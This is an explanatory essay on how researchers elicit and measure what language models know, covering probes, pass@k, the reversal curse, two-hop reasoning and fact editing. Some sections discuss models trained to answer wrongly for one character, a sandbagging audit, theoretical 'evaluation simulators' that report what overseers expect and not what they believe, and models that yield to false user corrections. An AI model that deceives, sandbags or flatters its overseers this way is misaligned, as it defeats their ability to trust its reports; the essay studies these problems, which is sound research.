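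The new arithmetic problems are less decisive evidence because they differ from MATH-500 in type as well as age. A model's habit of writing word problems out as code may help little with a long string of fractions when it can't run the code. AIME 2025 is closer in type to MATH-500, but it is harder and has only 30 problems. The best test would be a few hundred new problems that matched MATH-500 in subject and difficulty.

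In Shao's experiments, rewards unrelated to correctness nearly always failed to help Llama and OLMo, a family of open models. That fits both explanations, because these models lacked Qwen's habit of using code and Llama, at least, hadn't memorised the test. Later results are harder to explain by contamination in Qwen alone. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, but meaningless tokens instead of the problem. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. Neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the model must already have had whatever produced the higher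 score.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects to the contamination account because its own training problems don't appear in Qwen's listed sources. But a model trained on clean problems may still have memorised the test, and the paper acknowledges evidence that Qwen saw MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, calls it open because the studies use different prompts, settings and models. Random rewards seem able to bring out real habits in some models, but on MATH-500, memorisation and a low starting score could explain so much of Qwen's gain that the result is weak evidence of hidden mathematical ability.

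### When one success in many attempts counts

A single success is stronger evidence when there are many plausible wrong answers. Ten tries are too many for a four-option question, and 1,024 are too many for an AIME problem if the evaluator checks only the final number. Blind guessing would practically never produce a program that passes a thorough set of tests, because there are so many ways to write a faulty one. Yue's programming results are therefore harder to dismiss as luck than the maths results. It would help to report a guesser's pass@k beside the model's, preferably for a guesser that favours the same common answers as the model.

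A rare success is useful only if someone can recognise it. A user can test malware by running it, but a student with 100 answers to a maths problem, two of them correct, has no such test. If the student picks the most common answer, any wrong answer that appears at least three times will beat the right one. The success is the model's if it can pick out its own correct solution. But if only an evaluator with the answer key can identify it, the model has shown that it can produce the solution, not that it can solve the problem for someone without the key.

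The reasoning also has to be sound, and checking the answers to altered problems won't always reveal flaws in it. The base model's mistakes about the rhombus cancel out for every curve of that type, so it would still have given the right answer if the evaluator had changed the numbers. Harding and Sharadin might accept this as an ability to answer that one kind of question, as they would if Kevin had a rule of thumb that worked on every Ming vase. But it isn't evidence of a wider grasp of geometry, which an evaluator could have judged only by reading the solution.

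A model that fails a maths problem in all of a thousand attempts may still rank the right answer above the alternatives, so repeated failure is weaker evidence of inability than it seems.

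## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not say

People who can't recall an author's name may still recognise it in a list. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested for something similar in language models by sampling 1,000 answers to each of many factual questions, then using a probe to score the answers from the model's internal activations. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

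The three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, each answered about 1,700 questions on who had married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. The researchers chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. A person's spouse could be any of billions of people, whereas there are only about 200 capital cities.

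Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, score both, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

Random scores would give a K of about 0.5, and a K of 1 counts as full knowledge. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K across the questions than any external score does.

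The researchers tested three external scores. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for length. For the third, they gave the model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability that it would answer "yes". One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Here are Gemma's results for that question, without the length-adjusted score.

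| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

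The probe beat the best external score for every model and question type. The average relative gain was 40 per cent, which would be equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The gain was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, which was much better at judging answers than at writing them.

In 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list whenever the model hadn't produced it. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one. Pass@k would miss this knowledge because it counts only answers that the model writes.

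Luck probably explains few of these cases. If a list had 200 different wrong answers, random scores would rank the right answer first on about one question in 200. The paper's counts for the marriage questions imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question, although some questions may have had far fewer.

The hidden knowledge was of little practical use. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy to 23.7 per cent, from 21.2 per cent for the model's ordinary answer. Accuracy reached 32.0 per cent when the list also included the right answers the model had failed to produce, but someone had to know those answers to add them. The probe could therefore help someone with a shortlist much more than someone with only the question.

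### Whether the knowledge is in the probe

To train a probe, researchers first run the model on many questions with proposed answers and record its activations at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

The weights *w* and the constant *b* start at arbitrary values. Training adjusts them until right answers tend to get high probabilities and wrong ones low, while the language model stays the same. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 training questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They trained a probe at every layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

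The probe itself learns during training, so its success may not show what information the model contains. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies this problem with probes that label words by part of speech. Such a probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb and label it correctly without using anything the language model had computed about the sentence.

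Their solution was to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb. A language model can't have learned these labels from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the arbitrary ones selectivity. They tested a linear probe and small neural networks on activations from ELMo, an early language model, with these results in per cent:

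| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real labels, but the large network could have scored nearly as well by memorising words. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. The comparison also changed which layer of ELMo seemed to represent grammar best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

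Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), despite objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these tasks don't resemble real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best way to solve them is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on arbitrary labels fell substantially when the probe read a model with random weights. The score on arbitrary labels therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise, and selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the two.

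*Inside-Out* removed overlaps between its training and test facts, so memorising is a smaller danger there. The probe was not trained on who makes the Volvo B58, for example. A probe trained on arbitrary labels would presumably do no better than chance on new questions, so that control would reveal little. The greater danger is that the probe learned a general rule that favours right answers without reflecting any knowledge of the fact.

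One such rule would be to prefer answers the model is likely to give. The training questions fit this rule, because the right answer was always the model's first choice and the wrong one was sampled with much more randomness than usual. But a probe that followed the rule would rank an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples near the bottom, so the rule can't explain the most striking cases.

The form of the answers is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In the training set, right answers exactly matched names in a database, while wrong answers were whatever the model wrote. The right answers that the researchers added to the test lists came from the same database, so a probe that had learned to recognise the form of a database entry would favour them over phrases such as "BMW engines". To check this, the researchers could add a wrong name from the database, such as the writer of a different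 book, and count how often the probe ranked it first. If this happened in about 9 per cent of the questions, the result would not be evidence of hidden knowledge. If it almost never happened, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

The comparison also gives the probe an advantage over the external scores, because the probe learned from 2,000 solved examples and the external scores used none. A better prompt, or a few solved examples in it, might have helped the model judge the answers. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the researchers could test only three. Their result is good evidence that those three scores miss information the probe finds, but weaker evidence that the model couldn't have expressed that information if asked differently.

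### Four conditions for something like a belief

Even if the probe reads information that was already in the model, the model may not treat that information as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

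Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. This alone isn't enough, because other properties correlate with truth in any convenient set of test sentences. A probe might instead detect whether a claim is easy to verify online, or whether most Westerners believe it. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that was over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. Its training sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

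The probe in *Inside-Out* ranked answers more accurately than the external scores did, but it was tested mostly on obscure facts. The probe's first choice was usually wrong, even when the right answer was among the answers it ranked. For Herrmann and Levinstein's purposes, a better test would include facts that any capable model should know, and their negations.

Coherence requires the representation to stay the same when a sentence is reworded and to follow ordinary logic. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a high probability, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one. *Inside-Out* includes all rewordings of a question in its definition of knowledge but tested only one wording of each, to save computing time. The Volvo example is not encouraging, because the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, although the researchers counted both as right.

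Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. The evidence in *Inside-Out* is strongest on this criterion, since a single probe worked for marriages, books, products and record labels. But the probe was trained on all four, so we don't know whether it would work for a new subject such as chemistry. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against a single representation of truth in language models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements in a model's activations differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

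Finally, the model has to use the representation in deciding what to write. Researchers can test this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change. Gekhman and colleagues measured activations without changing them. In their most striking cases, the model never produces the correct answer, which suggests that it doesn't use the information when it writes. It might still use the information when someone asks whether a proposed answer is right. Researchers could test this directly by changing the activations at that point and checking whether the model's judgment reverses.

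So the finding partly meets the conditions of accuracy and uniformity, but there is little evidence that it meets the other two. It seems safer to say that the models contain information that helps identify the right answer than that they know the answer but don't say it.

### Models that err only for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that gave researchers more control over what a model knew and what it said. The researchers wanted to find out whether a probe could follow the truth when the model's answers didn't. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, the answer for Bob was the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so the model would accept 23 + 34 =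 57 for Alice and 23 + 34 = 67 for Bob.

The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions. They trained probes only on prompts with Alice, then tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would do this half the time. This measure resembles K, except that the two statements come from different questions.

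The best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probe scored 0.79, about 75 per cent of the way from the score for Bob's mistaken view (0.53) to the score for the truth in Alice's prompts (0.87).

Probes at the middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those at later layers sometimes matched the answer the model was about to give. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as it did at its best layer, which they could do without knowing the correct answers to Bob's questions.

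Some probes with random weights also did reasonably well on Bob's hard questions, even though Alice's easy questions were used only to decide which end of the scale meant "true". A good score from one probe therefore doesn't prove that training found something special. The result is convincing because it holds on average over many models and subjects.

Another method, which needed no labelled answers, searched for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. With a single question format, it recovered 67 per cent of the gap in one of the base models, Mistral 7B. When the researchers mixed at least ten formats, it recovered none of the gap. Herrmann and Levinstein would expect a method based on coherence alone to be this fragile, because many properties besides truth are consistent in the same way.

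Later experiments with other kinds of concealment gave less reliable results. In the sandbagging audit, for example, the probes missed one of the two sandbaggers. *Inside-Out* studied models that nobody had trained to make particular mistakes. Its probe recovered useful information but was far from reliable at identifying the truth.

Experiments with the quirky models can't show whether a probe detects the truth or what Alice would say, because Alice is always right and both kinds of probe give identical results. The same ambiguity arises when people train a model to report what it knows, because they can reward only the answers they consider right.

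### Training a model to report honestly

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to honestly report what it believes. "Latent" here means hidden from the people who ask, whether or not ordinary testing would reveal it. The problem is hardest when nobody can check the answer. Gekhman and colleagues could check answers against a database, but developers may one day want to ask a model about things that no database contains.

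In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (June 2026) proved that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee honest answers. They call an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable one given what it observes. An honest answer can therefore be false, as when a referee makes a wrong call because a linesman made a mistake. But if a model is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are right and honest answers are the same as true ones, so it seems reasonable to reward true answers and hope for an honest model.

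The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same measurements, so they can check the model's answers about temperature. They also want to ask whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The model may be able to infer this from the measurements better than the developers can, but they can reward its answer only according to their own best guess.

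Suppose the developers assume that every warm, dry day was sunny and every cold, wet day was overcast. One model learns to report what it believes, while another learns to predict what the developers will conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator. The two would answer as follows:

| Actual weather | Developers' conclusion | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
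| Warm, dry and sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Cold, wet and overcast | Overcast | Overcast | Overcast |
| Warm, dry and overcast | Sunny | Overcast | Sunny |

If the training data contains only the first two kinds of day, both models earn full reward and the developers can't tell them apart. The models differ only on a warm, dry and overcast day, when the developers' rule fails. The developers would probably think the simulator was right and the honest model wrong.

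The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside it, and the training method selects models only by their performance in training. Then the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. Under these assumptions, correct feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty.

Evaluators' mistakes during training make the problem worse. If 5 of 100 training days are warm, dry and overcast, the honest model earns 95 rewards and the simulator earns 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluators' mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, every model that maximizes reward in all situations is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a model can't predict them and may still do best by reporting what it believes.

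The proofs make several simplifying assumptions. Questions are only about the value of something, such as whether it was sunny, and everyone agrees on what they mean. The model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and the model is never wrong about what it observes. The result about mistakes during training also assumes that the model's answer affects only its reward. Most of these assumptions make honest reporting easier, so relaxing them is unlikely to remove the difficulty. For example, it is unclear what an honest answer about sunshine would be if the model had no matching concept.

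### What the theorem leaves possible

The proof relies mainly on the assumption that only reward affects which model training produces. Under that assumption, if two models earn the same reward, the reward can't guarantee the better one. In real training, the outcome also depends on the model's starting weights and on which solutions the training algorithm finds most easily, and these might favour honesty. Predicting the developers' mistakes requires a model of the developers as well as of the weather, which could make simulation harder to learn. But a model trained on large amounts of human writing may already be very good at predicting what people will conclude.

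The theorem therefore shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Developers could also reduce the risk by making more things observable. For example, a light sensor at the weather station would let them correct the simulator on warm, overcast days. They can't make the answer to every question observable, though, and they may not know which of their own assumptions are wrong.

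The theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so it also doesn't apply to feedback based on a model's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues list as a direction for future work. If a probe showed that the model represented the day as overcast while it answered "sunny", the developers could penalise the answer. But they would have to train the probe on days whose weather they could check. On those days the truth matches what the developers would conclude, so the probe might learn to detect their conclusions rather than the truth, for the same reason that the model might learn to state them.

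Researchers could test for this with a new kind of quirky model, in which Alice is right about easy questions but makes predictable mistakes on hard ones, while a third character is right about both. They would train a probe on Alice's easy questions and apply it to her hard ones. If the probe's outputs matched the correct answers, that would be evidence that probes can be more accurate than the labels people give them. If they matched Alice's mistakes, developers who relied on such a probe would risk mistaking their own opinions for the model's knowledge.

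## Knowledge spread across a model's prompts and parts

A model's knowledge can be scattered over contexts, so that the model gives a fact in answer to one question but not to another. In that case, one question is not enough to establish what the model knows. Knowledge can also be spread over the weights, so that no part of the model stores only one fact. It is then less clear that the model has separate pieces of knowledge that a question could elicit.

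### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't get from B back to A, which they called the reversal curse. When they asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. A fair test needs a valid inverse, however, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms doesn't always produce one. For example, "all dogs are animals" doesn't imply that all animals are dogs, so a model that doesn't infer the second statement from the first has made no mistake.

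The problem is smaller in newer models but hasn't gone away. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question gives the band and asks for the club, and a reverse question does the opposite. When OpenAI's GPT-5 had to reply at once, it could answer direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had evidently stored and reverse questions for 74 per cent. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

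Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that the options supply the name the model couldn't produce. If "Oasis" is in a list of bands, the model can recall where Oasis first played, which is the direct question.

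*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. The simplest experiment used 40,000 statements about 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, with every fact stated in both directions. The researchers left out the reversed versions of 200 facts and trained models on the rest. With ordinary next-token training, the models got almost none of the missing 200 right, although they had seen thousands of other facts reversed. Training that also hid words and made the model fill them in raised the score to about 100 per cent. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, the score fell to zero.

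Even in the models that succeeded, the activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and the researchers found no simple (linear) rule for getting from one to the other. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. An evaluator who used such training to elicit reversed answers might therefore be adding those entries rather than revealing them.

### A table of what is accessible and when

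The philosophy paper *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes the same pattern in people, using the example of a man called Jack. If you ask Jack how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she's the person in apartment 23-H, but if you ask him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice lives there, he should be able to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither.

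Elga and Rayo propose to stop asking for a single verdict and instead list what Jack can access under each "elicitation condition", meaning each situation that might call for the information. They compare his memory to a phone book. A book sorted by number contains the same listings as one sorted by name, but only the book sorted by number quickly tells you who is calling. For a model with the reversal curse, a table for the fact about Oasis might look like this:

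| Elicitation condition | What the model can supply |
|---|---|
| Given the band, asked for the club | The Boardwalk |
| Given the club, asked for the band, with an immediate answer | Nothing reliable |
| Given the club, asked for the band, with time to reason | Often Oasis |
| Given the club and four bands to choose from | Oasis |

The table doesn't show how the model stores the fact, so it would look the same whether there was one entry or two. Whoever builds it does have to decide how finely to divide the conditions. A row for every possible prompt would only list the model's outputs, while a single row would hide the difference between the two directions. Elga and Rayo recommend rows fine enough to predict what the agent will do and coarse enough to give a systematic description.

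Rows for different wordings are worth including even though Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, because those tests compared overall performance. If a model missed 100 facts only in one wording and another 100 only in the other, its two scores would be identical, even though wording mattered for 200 facts.

A row can also contain information that the condition itself supplied. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers can spell "dreamt" but still get stuck. When they hear the answer, they feel they already knew it, and they probably did, but someone who had never seen the word could repeat it just as well. An evaluator who gives a model a hint therefore needs the known-guesser control.

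In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give each condition its own set of degrees of belief. An evaluator can similarly put a success rate in each row, since models often answer correctly only some of the time.

### After a false correction

Earlier turns in a conversation can greatly affect a model's answers. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model, asserted a particular wrong answer, insisted on it and appealed to authority, stopping as soon as the model accepted it. They then edited the conversation in several ways and asked the original question again, always in the same words.

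Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when the whole argument was still in its context. When the researchers replaced the argument with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered correctly in 42. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model hadn't lost the facts. An evaluator who tested it only with the argument in context would have scored it at 35 per cent instead of 91.

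Removing only the pressure helped much less. In a related comparison, the model was right in 23 of 46 cases when the conversation still contained its own correct first answer, and in 42 when the conversation was empty. This odd result may be due to the final question, which included an instruction to disregard any prior claims. The model might have followed it and discarded its own correct answer.

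Only the Llama 3B result survived statistical correction for the number of comparisons. Other models behaved quite differently. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted false corrections 93 per cent of the time, close to Llama's 96, but when asked again in the same conversation, it was right in all 62 cases. Llama was right in 8 per cent, although on a different set of questions. A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that the model still accepts the false claim. Five models together gave 126 answers with the argument in view. Of these, 58 weren't correct, but only 20 of those repeated the claim. Most of the others hedged or declined to answer.

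### Two facts that don't meet

Some questions require a model to combine two facts through an unstated link. To give the birth year of the author of *Emma*, a model has to get from the novel to Jane Austen and from Jane Austen to 1775. It may have learned both facts and still fail. A right answer doesn't prove that it combined them, because a page in its training data may have mentioned the novel and the year together. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether models answer such questions in steps or store the combined relation.

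Researchers can rule out this shortcut by inventing the facts. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models, including GPT-4o, on fictional facts, with the two needed for each question in separate documents. The models could answer when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. They could answer without writing out their reasoning if the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

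In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found a similar failure in models trained from scratch on an artificial corpus. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, answered almost no two-step questions if the linking name hadn't appeared in any two-step training example. They then designed models that run through the same layers twice and pass the linking name from one round to the next as a token. This does inside the model roughly what writing "Jane Austen" does on the page. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When the models were trained on every token, as language models normally are, accuracy rose and then fell, although the models could still recall both facts.

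A model can also fail to use facts it has already found. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model retrieved the linking name but its later layers often didn't use it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) removed the need for memory by putting every fact in the prompt. The prompt had seven short sentences: three giving a birth year, three each stating that two people were born in the same year, and a question. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. These models had much less training than commercial ones, so the result doesn't show what commercial models can do.

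Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites controlled evidence that models can recall a linking fact and use it before they write it down. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-27B did well on two-step puzzles after about 20 examples. The puzzles showed only starting points and answers, so the model may have needed the examples to work out which relations to use, not to learn how to combine them. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes training that brought a small Qwen model close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-step questions, though the training may have created the skill instead of eliciting it.

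### Who does the combining

In logic, a group has *distributed knowledge* of something if it follows from what the members collectively know, even if no single member knows it. Suppose Ann knows that a parcel came on Tuesday (P), and Ben knows that if it came on Tuesday, it came from Leeds (if P, then Q). Neither knows that the parcel came from Leeds (Q), but they could work it out by talking to each other. Formally, each person's knowledge rules out some possibilities, and the group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in all the possibilities that nobody has ruled out.

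A single person can also be in this position. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a chess player who doesn't realise that a move leads to an easy checkmate. The player can see the board and knows the rules, so they have the information they need but fail to access it. Schwarz warns, though, that picturing such a mind as storing its information in separate fragments is a crude simplification.

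A model that can't give the birth year of the author of *Emma* may have both of the facts it needs but fail to combine them. An evaluator can ask it who wrote *Emma*, take the answer, and then ask when Jane Austen was born. The model supplies both facts, but the evaluator worked out that the author's name was needed and carried it from one question to the next. Reporting that the model can answer two-step questions would therefore overstate its ability.

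To see how much the evaluator contributes, imagine two models, one that can only name a book's author and another that can only give a person's birth year. An evaluator who asks the first who wrote *Emma* and the second when Jane Austen was born will still get 1775, even though neither model has both facts. That answer therefore can't show that a single model can combine them. A general instruction to reason step by step is a better test because it doesn't name the author. Neither specialised model could reach the right answer with it, and a model that does has to identify Austen and then recall her birth year without help.

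The evaluator's contribution is trivial in the *Emma* example, but it may be the hardest part of other tasks. A model might be able to state every fact needed to diagnose a rare disease, but a doctor who knows which three facts to ask for has already done much of the diagnosis. Socrates gave Meno's slave similar help when he introduced the diagonal of the square.

### One fact in many weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some neural networks do not store facts as separate items that a question may or may not reach. They trained a small network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", were true, and another network to judge the same sentences plus one more. Both learned their sentences, but their weights differed throughout. Each weight helped to store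 many sentences at once, so nobody could point to the weights that held "dogs have fur" or the extra sentence.

Our ordinary idea of belief seems to require beliefs to be separate enough that one can cause an action while another plays no part. For example, we might say that a woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain, and not because she believed it matched her coat, although she believed both. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like their networks, people don't have beliefs of this kind. If language models work that way too, "the model knows that dogs have fur" may describe only its answers, not a particular state inside it.

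Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of *tacit knowledge*, which lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program with explicit knowledge looks up a rule or statement that someone has written down in it. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule predicts, whatever the cause. For instance, a network that tells cats from dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" if all the cats in its pictures have both. In a system with tacit knowledge, no part spells out the rule, but some structure inside the system causes the behaviour that the rule describes.

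Davies's account developed an idea from Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 simple sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately and another has learned the twenty words, so both understand all 100. But if the speaker who learned the words forgets one name, she loses ten sentences at once, because all ten depended on the same piece of knowledge. Davies would credit only her with tacit knowledge of what the words mean.

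Davies doubted that neural networks with distributed storage could have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that features of language models' design allow them to meet his conditions, such as the embedding layer, where each token enters the model as the same list of numbers whatever sentence it appears in. Her reply to Davies also offers a possible answer to the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon, because on this account a piece of knowledge doesn't need a separate place in the network as long as it has distinct effects.

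### Changing one fact

Researchers can test whether a piece of knowledge has its own effects by editing it. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) changed single facts in language models by altering the weights of a chosen layer. In Budding's example, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, and the model also writes that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit didn't mention the gate, so several of the model's answers about the tower's location appear to share a cause.

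A little algebra shows how a fact can be spread over many weights and still be separable. Suppose a layer is a grid of weights *W* that turns a list of numbers *k*, standing for "Eiffel Tower", into another list, *Wk*, which leads to "Paris". We want it to produce *v* instead, which leads to "Berlin". A simplified version of the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

This can change every weight in the grid. But for any other input *x*, the output changes by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by (*k* · *x*) / (*k* · *k*). If *x* is at right angles to *k*, the multiplier is zero and the output stays the same. If the multiplier is 0.5, the answer about something else shifts by half of the change. So even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon are right that no weight belongs to a single fact, a fact could still have its own effects. Experiments are needed to find out how well separated the facts in a real model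 are.

The evidence from the experiments is mixed. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where a fact appeared to be stored was a poor guide to where an edit would work best. A successful edit may therefore override the old fact from elsewhere in the model, much as training can teach a skill again without removing the lock on it. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that editing one fact often failed to change others that should have changed with it. If models store a fact and its reverse separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin might still name it when asked for a famous tower in Paris.

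These results support Budding's claim that models can contain structures that cause a group of related answers. But the groups don't match what we would count as single beliefs. Someone who knows where the Eiffel Tower is should be able to get from the tower to its city, from the city to the tower, and from either to the obvious consequences, but an edit to a model may change only some of these answers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's doubt about separate beliefs therefore still has some support, even if their argument from distributed storage doesn't establish it.

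### Whether scattered information is knowledge

Calderon and colleagues distinguish having information from being able to use it. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it can produce that fact in at least one of two tests that first show it the text leading up to the fact. It *knows* the fact if it can answer all four questions about it, two direct and two reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't recall about a quarter to a third of them.

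Part of that gap may come from how the researchers counted. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test and of answering each question correctly, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two tests 99 per cent of the time, but answer all four questions correctly only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). The difference would look like a large failure of recall, even though the questions were no harder than the tests. Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller.

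There is better evidence that the tests for encoding detect something real. When models trained to reason couldn't recall a fact directly, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded, but at most 20 per cent of those they hadn't. The unencoded facts act as a rough control because they show how often reasoning leads to a right answer without a stored fact.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, set out five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models and surveyed philosophers and computer scientists about them. One definition treats knowledge as true belief, but also requires the believer to accept what follows from that belief. By this standard, a model that has two facts but can't combine them lacks full knowledge. Likewise, if an edit to a model changes which club it names as Lionel Messi's, its answers about the city where he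 plays should change too. This standard resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a belief-like state be coherent.

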